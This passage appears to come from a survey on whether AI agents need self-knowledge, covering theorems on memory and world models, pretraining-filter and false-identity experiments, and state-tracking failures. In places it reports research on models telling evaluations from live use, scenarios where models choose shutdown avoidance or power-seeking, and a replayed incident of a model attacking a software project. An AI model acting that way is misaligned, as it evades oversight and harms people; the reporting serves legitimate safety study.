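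The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a command has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping a database, the bound at *n* = 101 is about 0.005, five times that probability, so an agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions without knowing that the danger exists.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem's guarantee didn't apply to these agents, because all of them failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and more so for agents that could handle longer goals. The proof establishes that an agent's choices contain the information needed to recover a model of its world, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

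This theorem is about the environment, but it has a consequence for self-knowledge because the probabilities it recovers are the chances that the agent's own actions will have certain results. If "write a script for this table" counts as one action, its success probability is a capability estimate, and the theorem implies that this estimate is implicit in how a broadly competent agent behaves.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even for an agent that sees nothing, because the goals refer to the true state of the world. Such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, but it must know the probabilities to choose which of two goals to attempt. Cifuentes points out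 that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. In the migration, "every customer record is in the new database" is a goal about the true state, and "the final check prints OK" is a goal about what the agent observes.

### Nayebi's bets

The results so far concern what an agent must know about how the world works in general. Keeping track of a particular situation takes memory, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that competent agents must have it. In the proof, a test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as rerunning the script for table 14 and getting a report of duplicate records. Before the actions take place, the agent bets on whether the result will occur, and it succeeds if it bets correctly.

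Let *p* be the probability of the result given the agent's history, and let *m* be the distance between *p* and one half. The best possible bet succeeds with probability ½ + *m*. Nayebi defines regret as the fraction of this that the agent gives up. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability *w*, its regret is exactly

*w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

If *p* is 0.9 and the agent bets wrongly 10% of the time, it succeeds 82% of the time instead of 90%, and its regret is about 0.089. An agent with low regret must usually be betting correctly when *p* is far from one half, but low regret shows little about what the agent knows when *p* is close to one half, because a wrong bet then barely lowers its chance of success.

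Suppose the agent starts a new session and sees the same thing whether or not it converted table 14 the day before. Rerunning the script will produce duplicates with probability 0.9 if it did and 0.1 if it didn't. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet on duplicates with the same probability *q* in both. It bets wrongly with probability 1 − *q* in the first case and *q* in the second, which averages to one half whatever *q* is. Its average success rate is therefore 50%, when 90% is achievable, and its average regret is 0.44.

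The general theorem applies this argument to pairs of histories that end in the same observation. It concerns cases where the agent's memory is the same for both histories, but the correct bets on the test are opposite and *p* is at least γ away from one half in each. The agent's average regret is at least half the frequency of these cases multiplied by 4γ / (1 + 2γ). With γ = 0.4, an agent whose average regret is 0.01 can face such cases at most about 2.3% of the time.

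The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that an agent does reasonably well at every goal, whereas Nayebi's only limits average regret. Nayebi's result is therefore easier to apply to real systems, which usually fail badly at something. Nayebi also proves an average-case version of Richens and colleagues' theorem for fully observed worlds. In this version, the model's error again shrinks as goals get longer, and single-step goals don't require an accurate model. Single-step goals can still require memory, though. The bet about table 14 has only one step, but an agent needs to remember the previous day to place it well.

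Working agents seldom place explicit bets. Nayebi argues that this does not matter, because any agent can commit internally to one of two plans before acting. But the argument holds only if the job rewards choosing the right plan. If rerunning a script is harmless, the agent gains nothing in the migration by predicting duplicates, although it would in an evaluation made up of bets. Whether a real job requires the agent to track a distinction therefore depends on the consequences of getting it wrong.

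### Two situations that look alike and need different actions

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) work with actions directly in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Throughout each task, the world stays in one of several hidden situations. The agent knows its goal and sees the current state, but it isn't told which situation it is in. Its memory can be any function of its history, and it chooses actions using only its memory and its goal.

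The theorem has two main conditions. First, there must be a point that looks the same in two of the situations, and every agent close enough to optimal must reach it with at least a certain probability in each. Second, no action at that point can be good in both situations, and in each situation the good actions must be better than all others by at least a certain amount, called the value gap.

Suppose the migration agent may be connected to either the test copy or the live database. In both cases it arrives at the same prompt with a draft script ready, and nothing on the screen identifies the database. On the test copy it should run the script immediately, because an error would only show what needs fixing and a backup would waste time. On the live database it should make a backup first, because a faulty script could destroy customer records. The firm scores the results the same way in both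 cases, crediting progress and penalizing delays and lost records, so the best action differs only because the actions have different consequences.

Let the agent reach the prompt with probability at least 0.9, at step 50 or earlier. Let each step of delay multiply the value of a reward by 0.99, and let the value gap be 0.2, on a scale where a perfect job is worth about 1. An agent with the same memory in both cases must run the script with the same probability in both. In at least one of them, then, it makes the wrong choice at least half the time. Its loss in that case is at least

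½ × 0.9 × 0.99^50 × 0.2 ≈ 0.054.

The theorem's threshold is half the probability of reaching the point, times the discount, times the value gap, which here comes to 0.054. If an agent falls short of the optimum by less than this in both situations, its memory at the prompt must differ between them.

The theorem also gives a minimum for how much the agent's memory must differ between the two situations. A wrong choice at the prompt, weighted by the chance of getting there, puts the agent at least 0.9 × 0.99^50 × 0.2 ≈ 0.109 below the optimum. If the agent is within 0.01 of the optimum in both situations, it can therefore choose wrongly at most 0.01 / 0.109 ≈ 9.2% of the time. This means it makes a backup at least 90.8% of the time on the live database and at most 9.2% of the time on the test copy. Since its choice depends on the database only through its memory, the two distributions of memory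 must be at least about 0.82 apart in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.82, an observer who could read the agent's memory and knew what to look for could tell which database it was connected to about 91% of the time, if the two were equally common.

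The discount has a large effect on long jobs. If the agent reached the prompt at step 500 and the other numbers stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 0.0006, mostly because a discount of 0.99 gives almost no weight to anything that happens that late. An agent within 0.01 of the optimum might then have no relevant memory. With a discount of 0.999, the threshold is again about 0.055. A firm that cares as much about its records on day three as on day one needs a discount very close to 1.

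### When there is nothing to remember yet

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any agent can be close to optimal. If nothing before the prompt reveals which database is open, an agent's memory is the same in both cases, so no agent can be close to optimal in both. The agent first needs a way to find out which database is open, such as a command that prints its address, and then has to remember the answer.

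Yamin and colleagues tested small learning agents in ForkWorld, a grid world where this problem is mild. A corridor leads to a fork, and the goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. The agent has the goal's location, but the "up" and "down" controls are swapped in half the tasks. It can detect a swap by trying either control, and if it goes the wrong way, it can walk back for a small penalty.

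An agent without memory reached the goal in 19% of tests, averaged over eight training runs. One that also saw its last few positions and actions reached it in 88%. Two versions with a more flexible learned memory reached it in 75% and 78%. When the agents first arrived at the fork, a simple classifier applied to their internal states identified whether the controls were swapped no better than chance. On later visits, it was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory but still no better than chance for the one without.

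Picking an arm at random would succeed half the time, so the agent without memory did much worse than it had to. Yamin and colleagues explain that it received contradictory training signals at the fork and often hesitated there or turned back. They present this as a prediction of the theorem, but the theorem is about how well an agent can do, not what training will produce. The failure is still a warning that an agent lacking a fact it needs may do worse than if it guessed.

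An agent working on a live database can't always try an action and then undo it, as the July 2026 incident with Prisma showed. When mistakes are this damaging and hard to reverse, the agent must have the relevant fact before it first faces the choice.

### Applying the test to the five kinds

The theorems suggest a general test for whether a set of tasks requires an agent to know a fact about itself. The set requires this if it includes two situations that differ in that fact but look the same to the agent at some point, and if the right action in each is clearly wrong in the other. The more often the agent reaches that point, and the more a mistake there lowers its performance, the worse an agent without this knowledge must perform. This is the strongest kind of necessity because it applies to every possible agent.

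State tracking clearly requires memory, because a finished table and an unfinished one can look the same at the start of a new session, and the agent should skip the first and convert the second. The agent also needs to know how much time is left, because it should attempt the table with a dozen date formats if it has two days but should probably hand it over if it has two hours. Nayebi's theorem covers these cases directly. Yamin and colleagues' theorem covers them only if each session counts as a new task, because it assumes that the hidden situation stays the same during a task, while progress changes. The agent doesn't need to remember which tables are finished if it uses a tool like the new version of Prisma, because it can then run everything again in either case.

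An agent needs only some kinds of self-locating knowledge. It needs to know which database it is connected to, for the reasons above. Which company trained it usually makes no difference to the next step. Its deployment name matters if a rule applies to MIG-7 but not to MIG-8 and the two otherwise see the same things. If the firm wants the same work done either way, whether the whole job is a staged evaluation makes no difference to the right action. The agent would need to know that only if its goal rewarded different behaviour in tests and in real use.

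Whether the theorem requires an agent to know its permissions depends on how the goal is written. Suppose one deployment is allowed to delete the old records and another is not, but the database accepts the deletion from both and the same things happen afterwards. In Yamin and colleagues' setup, the value of an outcome depends only on the goal and what happens, not on the hidden situation. Deletion is therefore worth the same in both deployments, so the value gap is zero and the agent doesn't need to know which deployment it is in. The requirement appears only if the goal penalises unauthorised actions and those actions have a consequence that the penalty can depend on, such as an auditor's report that follows only unauthorised deletions.

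Capability estimates matter when the agent has a worthwhile alternative to trying. If its only options are to attempt the difficult table or leave it undone, and a failed attempt does little harm, it should try whatever its chances. If it can hand the table to a human specialist, it should try only if it is capable enough.

The options also affect how precise the estimate must be. Nayebi shows that simple yes-or-no bets cannot reveal how confident an agent is, since the best bet is the same at a 60% chance as at 90%. But to choose well over repeated choices between a test and lotteries with various known chances of winning, the agent must know roughly how likely the test is to succeed. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced and an average regret of 0.01, the probabilities recovered from the agent's choices have a typical error of at most 0.15. Choosing between attempting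 a table and passing it to colleagues with various success rates has the same structure, so an agent must know roughly how likely it is to succeed in order to delegate well.

A model's abilities may be much the same in every task, and in that case the theorems don't require it to remember them. The theorems compare situations that the same agent might be in, and a fact that never varies can't distinguish between those situations. Training could give the model a habit of handing off tables with mixed date formats, and the habit would work without any stored estimate of the model's own skill. Memory becomes necessary when ability varies in a way that the agent can't currently see, for example because some deployments lack a tool or because two earlier attempts at the same table failed.

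General facts about AI, such as that language models are networks trained on text and have limited context windows, fail the test for the same reason. They are true in all of the agent's situations, so the agent doesn't need to remember them to tell those situations apart. An agent might need to write notes because its context window is limited, but a trained habit of writing notes would work as well as understanding why. The exception is a job about AI, such as training another language model, where these facts matter as knowledge of the subject.

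### What counts as memory

These theorems place very few restrictions on where the agent keeps the information. In ForkWorld, Yamin and colleagues also trained an agent that had no memory but received a label stating whether the controls were swapped. It succeeded in every test because the label let it tell the two situations apart without remembering anything. Similarly, a line in the migration agent's prompt that reads "you are connected to the live database" would meet the requirement as well as an elaborate inner model of itself. So would notes kept outside the model, provided that the agent reads them before it acts.

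Yamin and colleagues write that an agent must encode a hidden fact of this kind "internally", but in their mathematics, memory is anything that is computed from the history and that the agent's choices depend on. For an agent built from a language model and a harness, memory can include the harness's files.

The theorems also leave open what form the information takes. Nayebi proves that if two agents have negligible regret and remember no more than their tasks require, their memories must encode the same distinctions, but each agent may label them differently. One agent might store "I am on the live database" and another only the digit 1, as long as the digit leads it to make a backup. The theorems therefore can't settle the dispute over whether action needs first-person beliefs, since Cappelen and Dever's action inventory could also meet the theorems' requirements.

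The theorems also do not cover anything that the tasks never test. If a company trains its agent only on test copies, where the right move is always to run the script immediately, the agent could score perfectly without being able to recognise a live database. The score would not reveal this gap before the agent was first connected to one.

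## Removing facts about AI, and changing what a model is told it is

The theorems imply that the migration agent could, in principle, do without general facts about AI or knowledge of which company trained it. But they describe the best that any agent could do, and a real model may have learned to rely on such facts. Researchers can check by removing the facts from a model's training, or by telling the model something false about itself, and seeing whether it does worse at its task. The removal experiments so far use small models, and the experiments with false identities mostly measure what models believe or prefer rather than how much they get done.

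### What the Situational Awareness Dataset measures

The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) tests both kinds of knowledge. It has seven categories of task and more than 13,000 questions, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Some questions are about the model itself. Li and colleagues give as examples its name, its number of parameters, details of its training and the web addresses that other software uses to reach it. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), which presents a related test, lists other tasks in the dataset, including recognising one's own writing, identifying the setting one is deployed in, and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge. One such instruction might require one answer from OpenAI's models and a different answer from all others.

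Scores on the dataset are hard to interpret. Uuk and colleagues point out that the scores correlate moderately with those on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, so a high score may partly reflect general ability. The questions are also far removed from agent work. For example, a model loses a point for not knowing its parameter count, which it wouldn't need for the migration.

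Later models still did badly at recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), researchers showed models passages of 100 or 500 words and asked each model whether it had written them. Most models fell below a baseline of 90% accuracy, and GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never identified a passage as their own. GPT-5 was one of the strongest coding models of its time, so a model can evidently write good software without recognising its own text.

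Some models can partly tell evaluations from live use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect this distinction in the internal activity of 35 open models as they read texts. The classifiers usually worked best on layers in the first half of the network. When the researchers altered this signal at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's ability to tell the two settings apart fell from 0.676 to 0.552, where 0.5 is guessing. A random alteration of the same shape had no such effect. Developers may therefore be able to weaken this piece of self-locating knowledge after training, but the result doesn't show whether a model's work would suffer.

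### Pretraining with most discussion of AI removed

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters and varied what the text said about AI. Their filter targeted discussion of AI in general and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a shorter stage that follows. The researchers repeated documents that had passed the filter so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal amounts of text.

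The filtered model is the nearest real counterpart to Kokotajlo's GamerFriend, but it still knew the basics about AI because the filter deliberately preserved them. However, when the researchers told it to answer personality questions as an AI, its answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's. They take this as a sign that it had little idea how an AI is supposed to behave.

To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues wrote scenarios with two possible actions, including a misaligned one that served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%. Random answers would give 50%, so confusion can't explain the filtered model's lower rates. Some of the gap remained after post-training,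 the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. With the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the rates on the article questions were then 41% for the unfiltered model and 31% for the filtered one.

The effect on general abilities was small. Tice and colleagues compared the two models on seven standard tests after post-training.

| Test | Ability | Unfiltered | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
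| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 53% | 53% |
| ARC Easy | School science questions | 85% | 83% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 35% | 35% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 66% | 65% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE | Working with the letters in words | 33% | 28% |
| Average | | 49% | 48% |

The largest drop was in working with letters, which has no obvious connection to knowledge of AI. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so nobody knows how much two models trained on the same data would have differed by chance.

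The filter applied only to pretraining and midtraining. Both models then had the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, including about 300,000 from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with a chatbot, and about 228,000 that demonstrated tool use. The filtered model could have learned a good deal about being an AI assistant from these conversations before anyone tested its abilities. The table therefore supports only the limited conclusion that a model can miss most discussion of AI during pretraining and still end up about as capable on short questions.

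Tice and colleagues didn't test any long agent task. They write that more realistic tests would need long contexts, tools and the software that turns a model into an agent, and that their models couldn't handle these. The models are also far smaller than the ones companies use as agents. A fact that makes no difference to an arithmetic problem might still matter in a three-day migration, perhaps by helping the agent anticipate its own memory lapses.

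Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, equal to about 1% of the training data, reduced misalignment more than removal did. It brought the rate on the article questions down to 9% without any filtering. Developers who worry about what a model learns from stories of dangerous AI may do better to add examples of AI behaving well than to keep the model from learning about AI. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out particular material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

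### A coding agent raised on text from before 1931

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an experiment that had a different purpose but is closer to agent work. The researchers pretrained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text published before 1931, when there were no electronic computers or language models. The model still learned some later facts from misdated documents, such as the existence of the United Nations. The researchers also trained a twin with the same design on text from the modern web.

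In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm reports that a developer fine-tuned the old-text model on 100,000 recorded runs of agents solving software problems. The test used 446 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in software projects. In each of five attempts at the whole set, the agent solved between 16 and 23 tasks, an average of 4.48%. A web-trained model with the same fine-tuning averaged 5.75% over three attempts.

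The web-trained agent's lead could be chance, because the results varied so much between attempts. Even if the lead is real, facts about AI would explain only part of it, since the old-text model had also seen nothing written about programming. Levine and colleagues found that their pre-1931 models could write only one-line programs or slightly modify examples they were given. The old-text model must therefore have learned to work as an agent almost entirely from the recorded runs.

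This makes it doubtful that a model needs to have read about AI to act as an agent. But the recorded runs may have taught the model something about AI. Both agents also failed at about 95% of the tasks, which is too often for a firm to trust them with its customer records, so the comparison can't show what happens near a success rate that a firm would accept.

### Telling models that they are something else

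Giving a model a false identity takes much less work than pretraining it again, because it needs only one line in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that the model reads before anything else. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) copied the style of ChatGPT's own opening lines and changed the name, telling another company's model that it was ChatGPT, or that it was Claude Sonnet, trained by Anthropic. The study tested how strongly models favour themselves, so its results concern attitudes and don't show whether a misinformed model works any worse.

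A false name leaves many of a model's habits in place. *Forty Questions* (2026) profiled 94 models by their one-word answers to a fixed set of questions, then told 14 of them, "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." When each of the 14 was asked 31 questions four times, its answers still identified it among the 94 in 91% of cases, compared with 100% without a system prompt. The false name probably also has little effect on how well a model writes database scripts, though one-word answers don't measure that.

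The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training text how AI systems behave and then behave accordingly. If so, a false name could also do harm, because a model that believes it is an older, weaker one might imitate that model's mistakes. Experiments that count finished tasks could test whether this happens in agent work, and how often.

Experiments in which a model is told whether it is being tested or in live use have another difficulty, because the model may not believe what it is told. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models whose system prompt stated that they were deployed still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the style of the text. Cues in the wording of a prompt could override the explicit statement. Even if a model believes what it is told,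 its behaviour may not change. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident in which a model had attacked a software project, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

The ForkWorld agent that relied on a label had learned in training that the label was reliable. A language model reads "you are connected to the live database" alongside many other signs, and it may trust those signs over the sentence if they conflict. So if adding the sentence brings no improvement, that alone doesn't show that the knowledge is useless. The researcher also has to check that the model believed the sentence.

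A direct test would be to run the same agent on the same database migration many times, with its true name, a false name or no name in the prompt, and compare how many tables it moves correctly in each case. The theorems give no reason to expect the name to make a difference unless a rule depends on it, but they do give reason to expect a difference if the prompt misidentifies the database.

### Models that get their own names wrong

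Models often get their own names wrong in ordinary use, even when no one has misled them. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) distinguishes several forms of this confusion. A model may claim to be another model, give web addresses or documentation that belong to another service, or claim abilities that only another model has. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test how consistently models describe themselves. The models that misidentified their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

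Users of coding tools notice these mistakes and sometimes conclude that the company has secretly given them a cheaper model. The Cursor user qurore reported in *Model Discrepancy* that Claude Sonnet 4 was calling itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user had also seen frequent errors in its code and suspected that the older model was writing it. In January 2026, another user made a similar complaint about Google's Antigravity in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*.

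Cursor's staff give a simpler explanation in the thread *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*. They say that Cursor never swaps the model a user has chosen, and that Claude 4's training data included text about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a system prompt, the model has no newer information to correct that text. The staff ask users to report problems with the quality of the work separately. Cursor has an interest in denying that it swaps models, but outdated training text would produce this mistake.

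None of this shows that models do worse work when they get their name wrong, because qurore didn't compare the code from those sessions with code from sessions in which the model got its name right. The errors could equally have come from a hard codebase, and a user who already suspects a swap is likely to notice more of them.

A model's ignorance of its own name does cause trouble when an instruction depends on that name. In the Cursor thread *Strange name of the model Claude Sonnet 4*, one user describes an app that could switch between models from many companies. Its shared prompt had instructions of the form "if you're this model, do this". The user says these stopped working because OpenAI's models after GPT-4 no longer knew their own names. This is one person's recollection, but the migration agent has the same problem with the rule about MIG-7. The app's software could have solved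 it by inserting the right instruction for each model.

### When the job involves AI

An agent needs general facts about AI when AI is the subject of its work. For example, an agent that builds a customer-service chatbot has to choose a language model, write the model's name into the code and send requests in a format the model accepts. The chatbot won't run if the name is out of date.

Outdated model names are a common problem in software already in use. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the provider had shut the model down. In 94% of applications, the fix involved editing the source code because the model's name was written directly into it. Of the late changes that Kim's coders checked, 45% mentioned no breakage, but some applications failed without anyone noticing.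 One that identified dog breeds had an error handler that turned every failed request into the answer "Golden Retriever".

Correcting the model's name isn't always enough, because a newer model may reject settings that the older one accepted. A developer who fine-tuned a retired model also loses the fine-tuning. For applications that used a fine-tuned model, the typical change added 693 lines of code, compared with 6 for applications that only sent prompts. An agent whose job is to fine-tune a model therefore needs to know how long the provider intends to support that model.

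Kim's data don't show that AI agents chose the outdated names. An AI coding assistant is listed as a co-author on 43% of the changes, but these are mostly the repairs, and Kim doesn't interpret the figure. Still, an agent that picks a model from memory relies on training text that ends at some date, and earlier models have had more time to appear in other people's code. According to trackers Kim cites, a model typically lasts 6 to 12 months, so the names an agent remembers best may belong to models that no longer exist.

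Training a model on more facts about AI would help only until the next models are retired. The agent would do better to read the provider's current list of models before it writes the code. It needs to keep the habit of checking in its weights, much as a programmer checks a library's version without memorising every release.

The outdated fact can also be in the harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users set up sub-agents to handle parts of a job and name a model for each one. According to theorydelta, an anonymous guide for developers, entering "opus" requested an August 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.1, regardless of which model "opus" currently referred to on Anthropic's own service. In an organisation that allowed only Opus 4.6, the request failed. The guide is a weak source for how widespread the fault was. But if its account is right, even a main agent that knew every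 current model would have made the same failed request, because the software chose the version.

Instructing a sub-agent also calls for some understanding of how language models work. If the migration agent hands table 14 to a sub-agent that starts with an empty context window, "convert it the same way as the last one" is useless unless the agent includes the script and the rules it has been following. As with note-taking, a trained habit of including them would be enough. But if the firm changed its harness so that sub-agents could read the main agent's notes, the habit would waste time, and understanding the reason for it would help the agent adjust.

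### Designs with little or no self-model

Some researchers have proposed deliberately leaving out self-knowledge, mainly for safety. Steve Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) describes a system that would learn to predict data from the internet and build a detailed model of the world, but would not identify anything in that model as itself. It might read that a laboratory in Mexico is running an AI project on a certain supercomputer and not conclude that the project is "me", even if it was running on that machine. Byrnes argues that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective, as in Lewis's example of the two gods.

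People would use the oracle by asking it for predictions. To find a cancer treatment, they could ask for the most likely story in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years, then try the treatment in the story. Byrnes expected such a system to be safe because it could hardly scheme to preserve itself without knowing that it was a computation running somewhere in the world. It could help improve its own design if people described that design to it in the third person.

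A commenter on the post agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but doubted that anyone knew how to build one. The commenter argued that anything that has to predict the world does better if it knows that it affects the world. Byrnes replied that a system can steer events only if it knows both what it is doing and how the world responds. He hoped to design the software to block the first kind of knowledge. Another commenter objected to the claim about safety, citing evolution, which has no knowledge of itself yet fills the world with more of the things it operates on.

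How much the first objection matters depends on the kind of training. When a model learns from a fixed collection of text, its predictions don't change what comes next, so knowing about its own influence helps it little. But an agent's next observation usually depends on what it has just done. The migration agent will predict the new database's contents badly if it can't tell that its own script put them there. Byrnes thought that a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself, and that his proposal was incompatible with reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train agents. His follow-up, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, replaced the original proposal, and in a later note on the follow-up he says he is no longer excited about this direction.

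*The Reasoning Trap* adds a more general argument that self-knowledge would return. It starts from the premise that current models already know some facts about themselves, such as that they are AI systems and have no lasting memory. It then assumes that any general improvement in reasoning also improves reasoning about these facts, and concludes that better reasoning produces more situational awareness. It counts the form of a conversation and the model's own earlier responses as further premises, so a model trained on filtered text would still have something to reason from. The argument is an informal proof and depends heavily on its assumption about reasoning, which is plausible for logic because logic works the same way on any subject. The argument does not measure how fast self-knowledge would grow.

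Training on tasks also rewards a model for using such knowledge, as it did for Kokotajlo's HelperBot. But training strengthens only the knowledge that affects the reward. Training on migrations would reward an agent for recognising a live database and noticing which tables it had already moved. It would not reward the agent for knowing which company trained it, unless some tasks depended on that. The reply to Byrnes is therefore strong for facts about the agent's immediate situation and much weaker for facts about its origins.

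Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more recent design, the Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no persistent goals or situational awareness, and would estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct, given what is known. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals and what actions it can take. They want to keep the intelligence and remove as much of the other two as possible. They suggest using the system for scientific research and as a check on other AI systems.

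A Scientist AI could help with the migration without being the agent that carries it out. Before each script ran, the harness could have the Scientist AI estimate how likely the script was to destroy records in a database with a given description, and block the script if the risk was too high. The estimate would require knowledge of scripts and databases, but not of what the Scientist AI was or where it was running. The harness would have to supply a correct description of the database, so information about which database was live would still have to exist somewhere in the system.

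Bengio and colleagues also explain how somebody could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. They describe this as a danger to guard against, but the same method would let a model with no concept of itself do long tasks. On day three of the migration, the question would have to include which tables were finished, which database was open and what the firm allowed. If the harness left out that the billing tables were off limits, the model would have no reason to avoid them.

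## Experiments on tracking state, progress and remaining budget

A language model's weights don't change while it works on a job. On the third day of the migration, they contain nothing about the first two days, so the agent has to get any knowledge of its own progress from text. The theorems on memory show that a competent agent needs this information somewhere, but they don't show how well real agents keep it. Researchers have tested that by giving models a simple record to maintain, letting them run a simulated business, and telling some agents how much time or budget they have left while others have to guess.

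### What survives the end of a context window

Files the agent has changed and notes it has written are outside the context window, so they remain when the window fills. The agent's reasoning, the output of its commands and the user's remarks are inside it. To handle these, the harness can use compaction or what Anthropic calls a context reset, which clears the whole window and starts a new session from a handover document. That document has to contain everything the new session needs.

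Both methods discard material before anyone knows what later steps will need. Suppose that on the first day the agent found forty customers in table 14 with two accounts each, and merged each pair of accounts. If the summary records only "table 14 done", then on the third day the agent will find that the new table has forty fewer rows than the old one, and may mistake this for an error and restore the duplicates.

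Anthropic's hosted agent service guards against this by keeping a log of the whole session outside the context window. The model can request any part of the log, such as the events just before an error. The agent can therefore recover details that the summary left out, provided it realises that something is missing.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each of the sixty tables takes ten steps, the agent gets each step right with the same probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing is *p*^600, which is 0.2% if *p* is 0.99, 55% if it is 0.999, and 94% if it is 0.9999. An agent that makes one mistake in a hundred steps would do very well on a short test but almost never finish the migration.

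In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task an agent can handle. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* can complete tasks of about ln *s* / ln *p* steps at a success rate of *s*. With *p* = 0.999, that is 693 steps at a success rate of 50%, but only 10 steps at 99%.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Neither is true of most real work. For instance, the migration agent compares row counts after each table. If its checks catch nine out of ten mistakes and it repairs every one they catch, then with *p* = 0.999 it does as well as an unchecked agent with *p* = 0.9999.

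Mistakes also come in clusters. An agent that wrongly records table 14 as finished is likely to get later decisions about that table wrong too. For a given average error rate, clustering can make flawless runs more common. If half of an agent's runs are perfect and the other half average one mistake per 500 steps, the average step accuracy is 0.999, and 65% of runs get through 600 steps without a mistake, compared with 55% if every run had the same error rate. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will finish a long job.

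### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long plan that is given to them. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the first two words stood for 46 and −19, the correct answers were 46 and 27. The model needed no outside knowledge and never had to decide what to do next.

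The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Tested on separate parts of the task, models stayed nearly perfect over many turns if they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two new numbers. Their accuracy slowly fell when they had to add a given number to a running total, and it fell faster when they also had to look the number up. The models could do every operation in the task, but they could not reliably maintain a state while doing something else.

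Accuracy on individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they filled the record of earlier turns with correct answers or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect, while smaller ones had lost some accuracy because the conversation was long. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, and making the models larger did not prevent this.

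They call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning in training to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes is another mistake.

Explicit reasoning removed the effect, at least in the Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to recheck their previous total every turn helped one model family at first, but it used up the context window sooner and introduced new arithmetic errors.

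Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up the values of 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Even very large models that answered directly managed no more than six. Current models have surely passed these figures. Since most agents now reason before they act, self-conditioning may be much weaker in practice than in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models that answered directly.

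It's harder to say how much self-conditioning matters in real agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled it, for example because the agent misjudged its progress from its own earlier output. They admit that such judgements are subjective. The main experiment measures how well a model carries a state forward in its own text, but it doesn't show that long tasks require this, since a two-line program could keep the total perfectly.

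### Agents that misjudged their own deliveries

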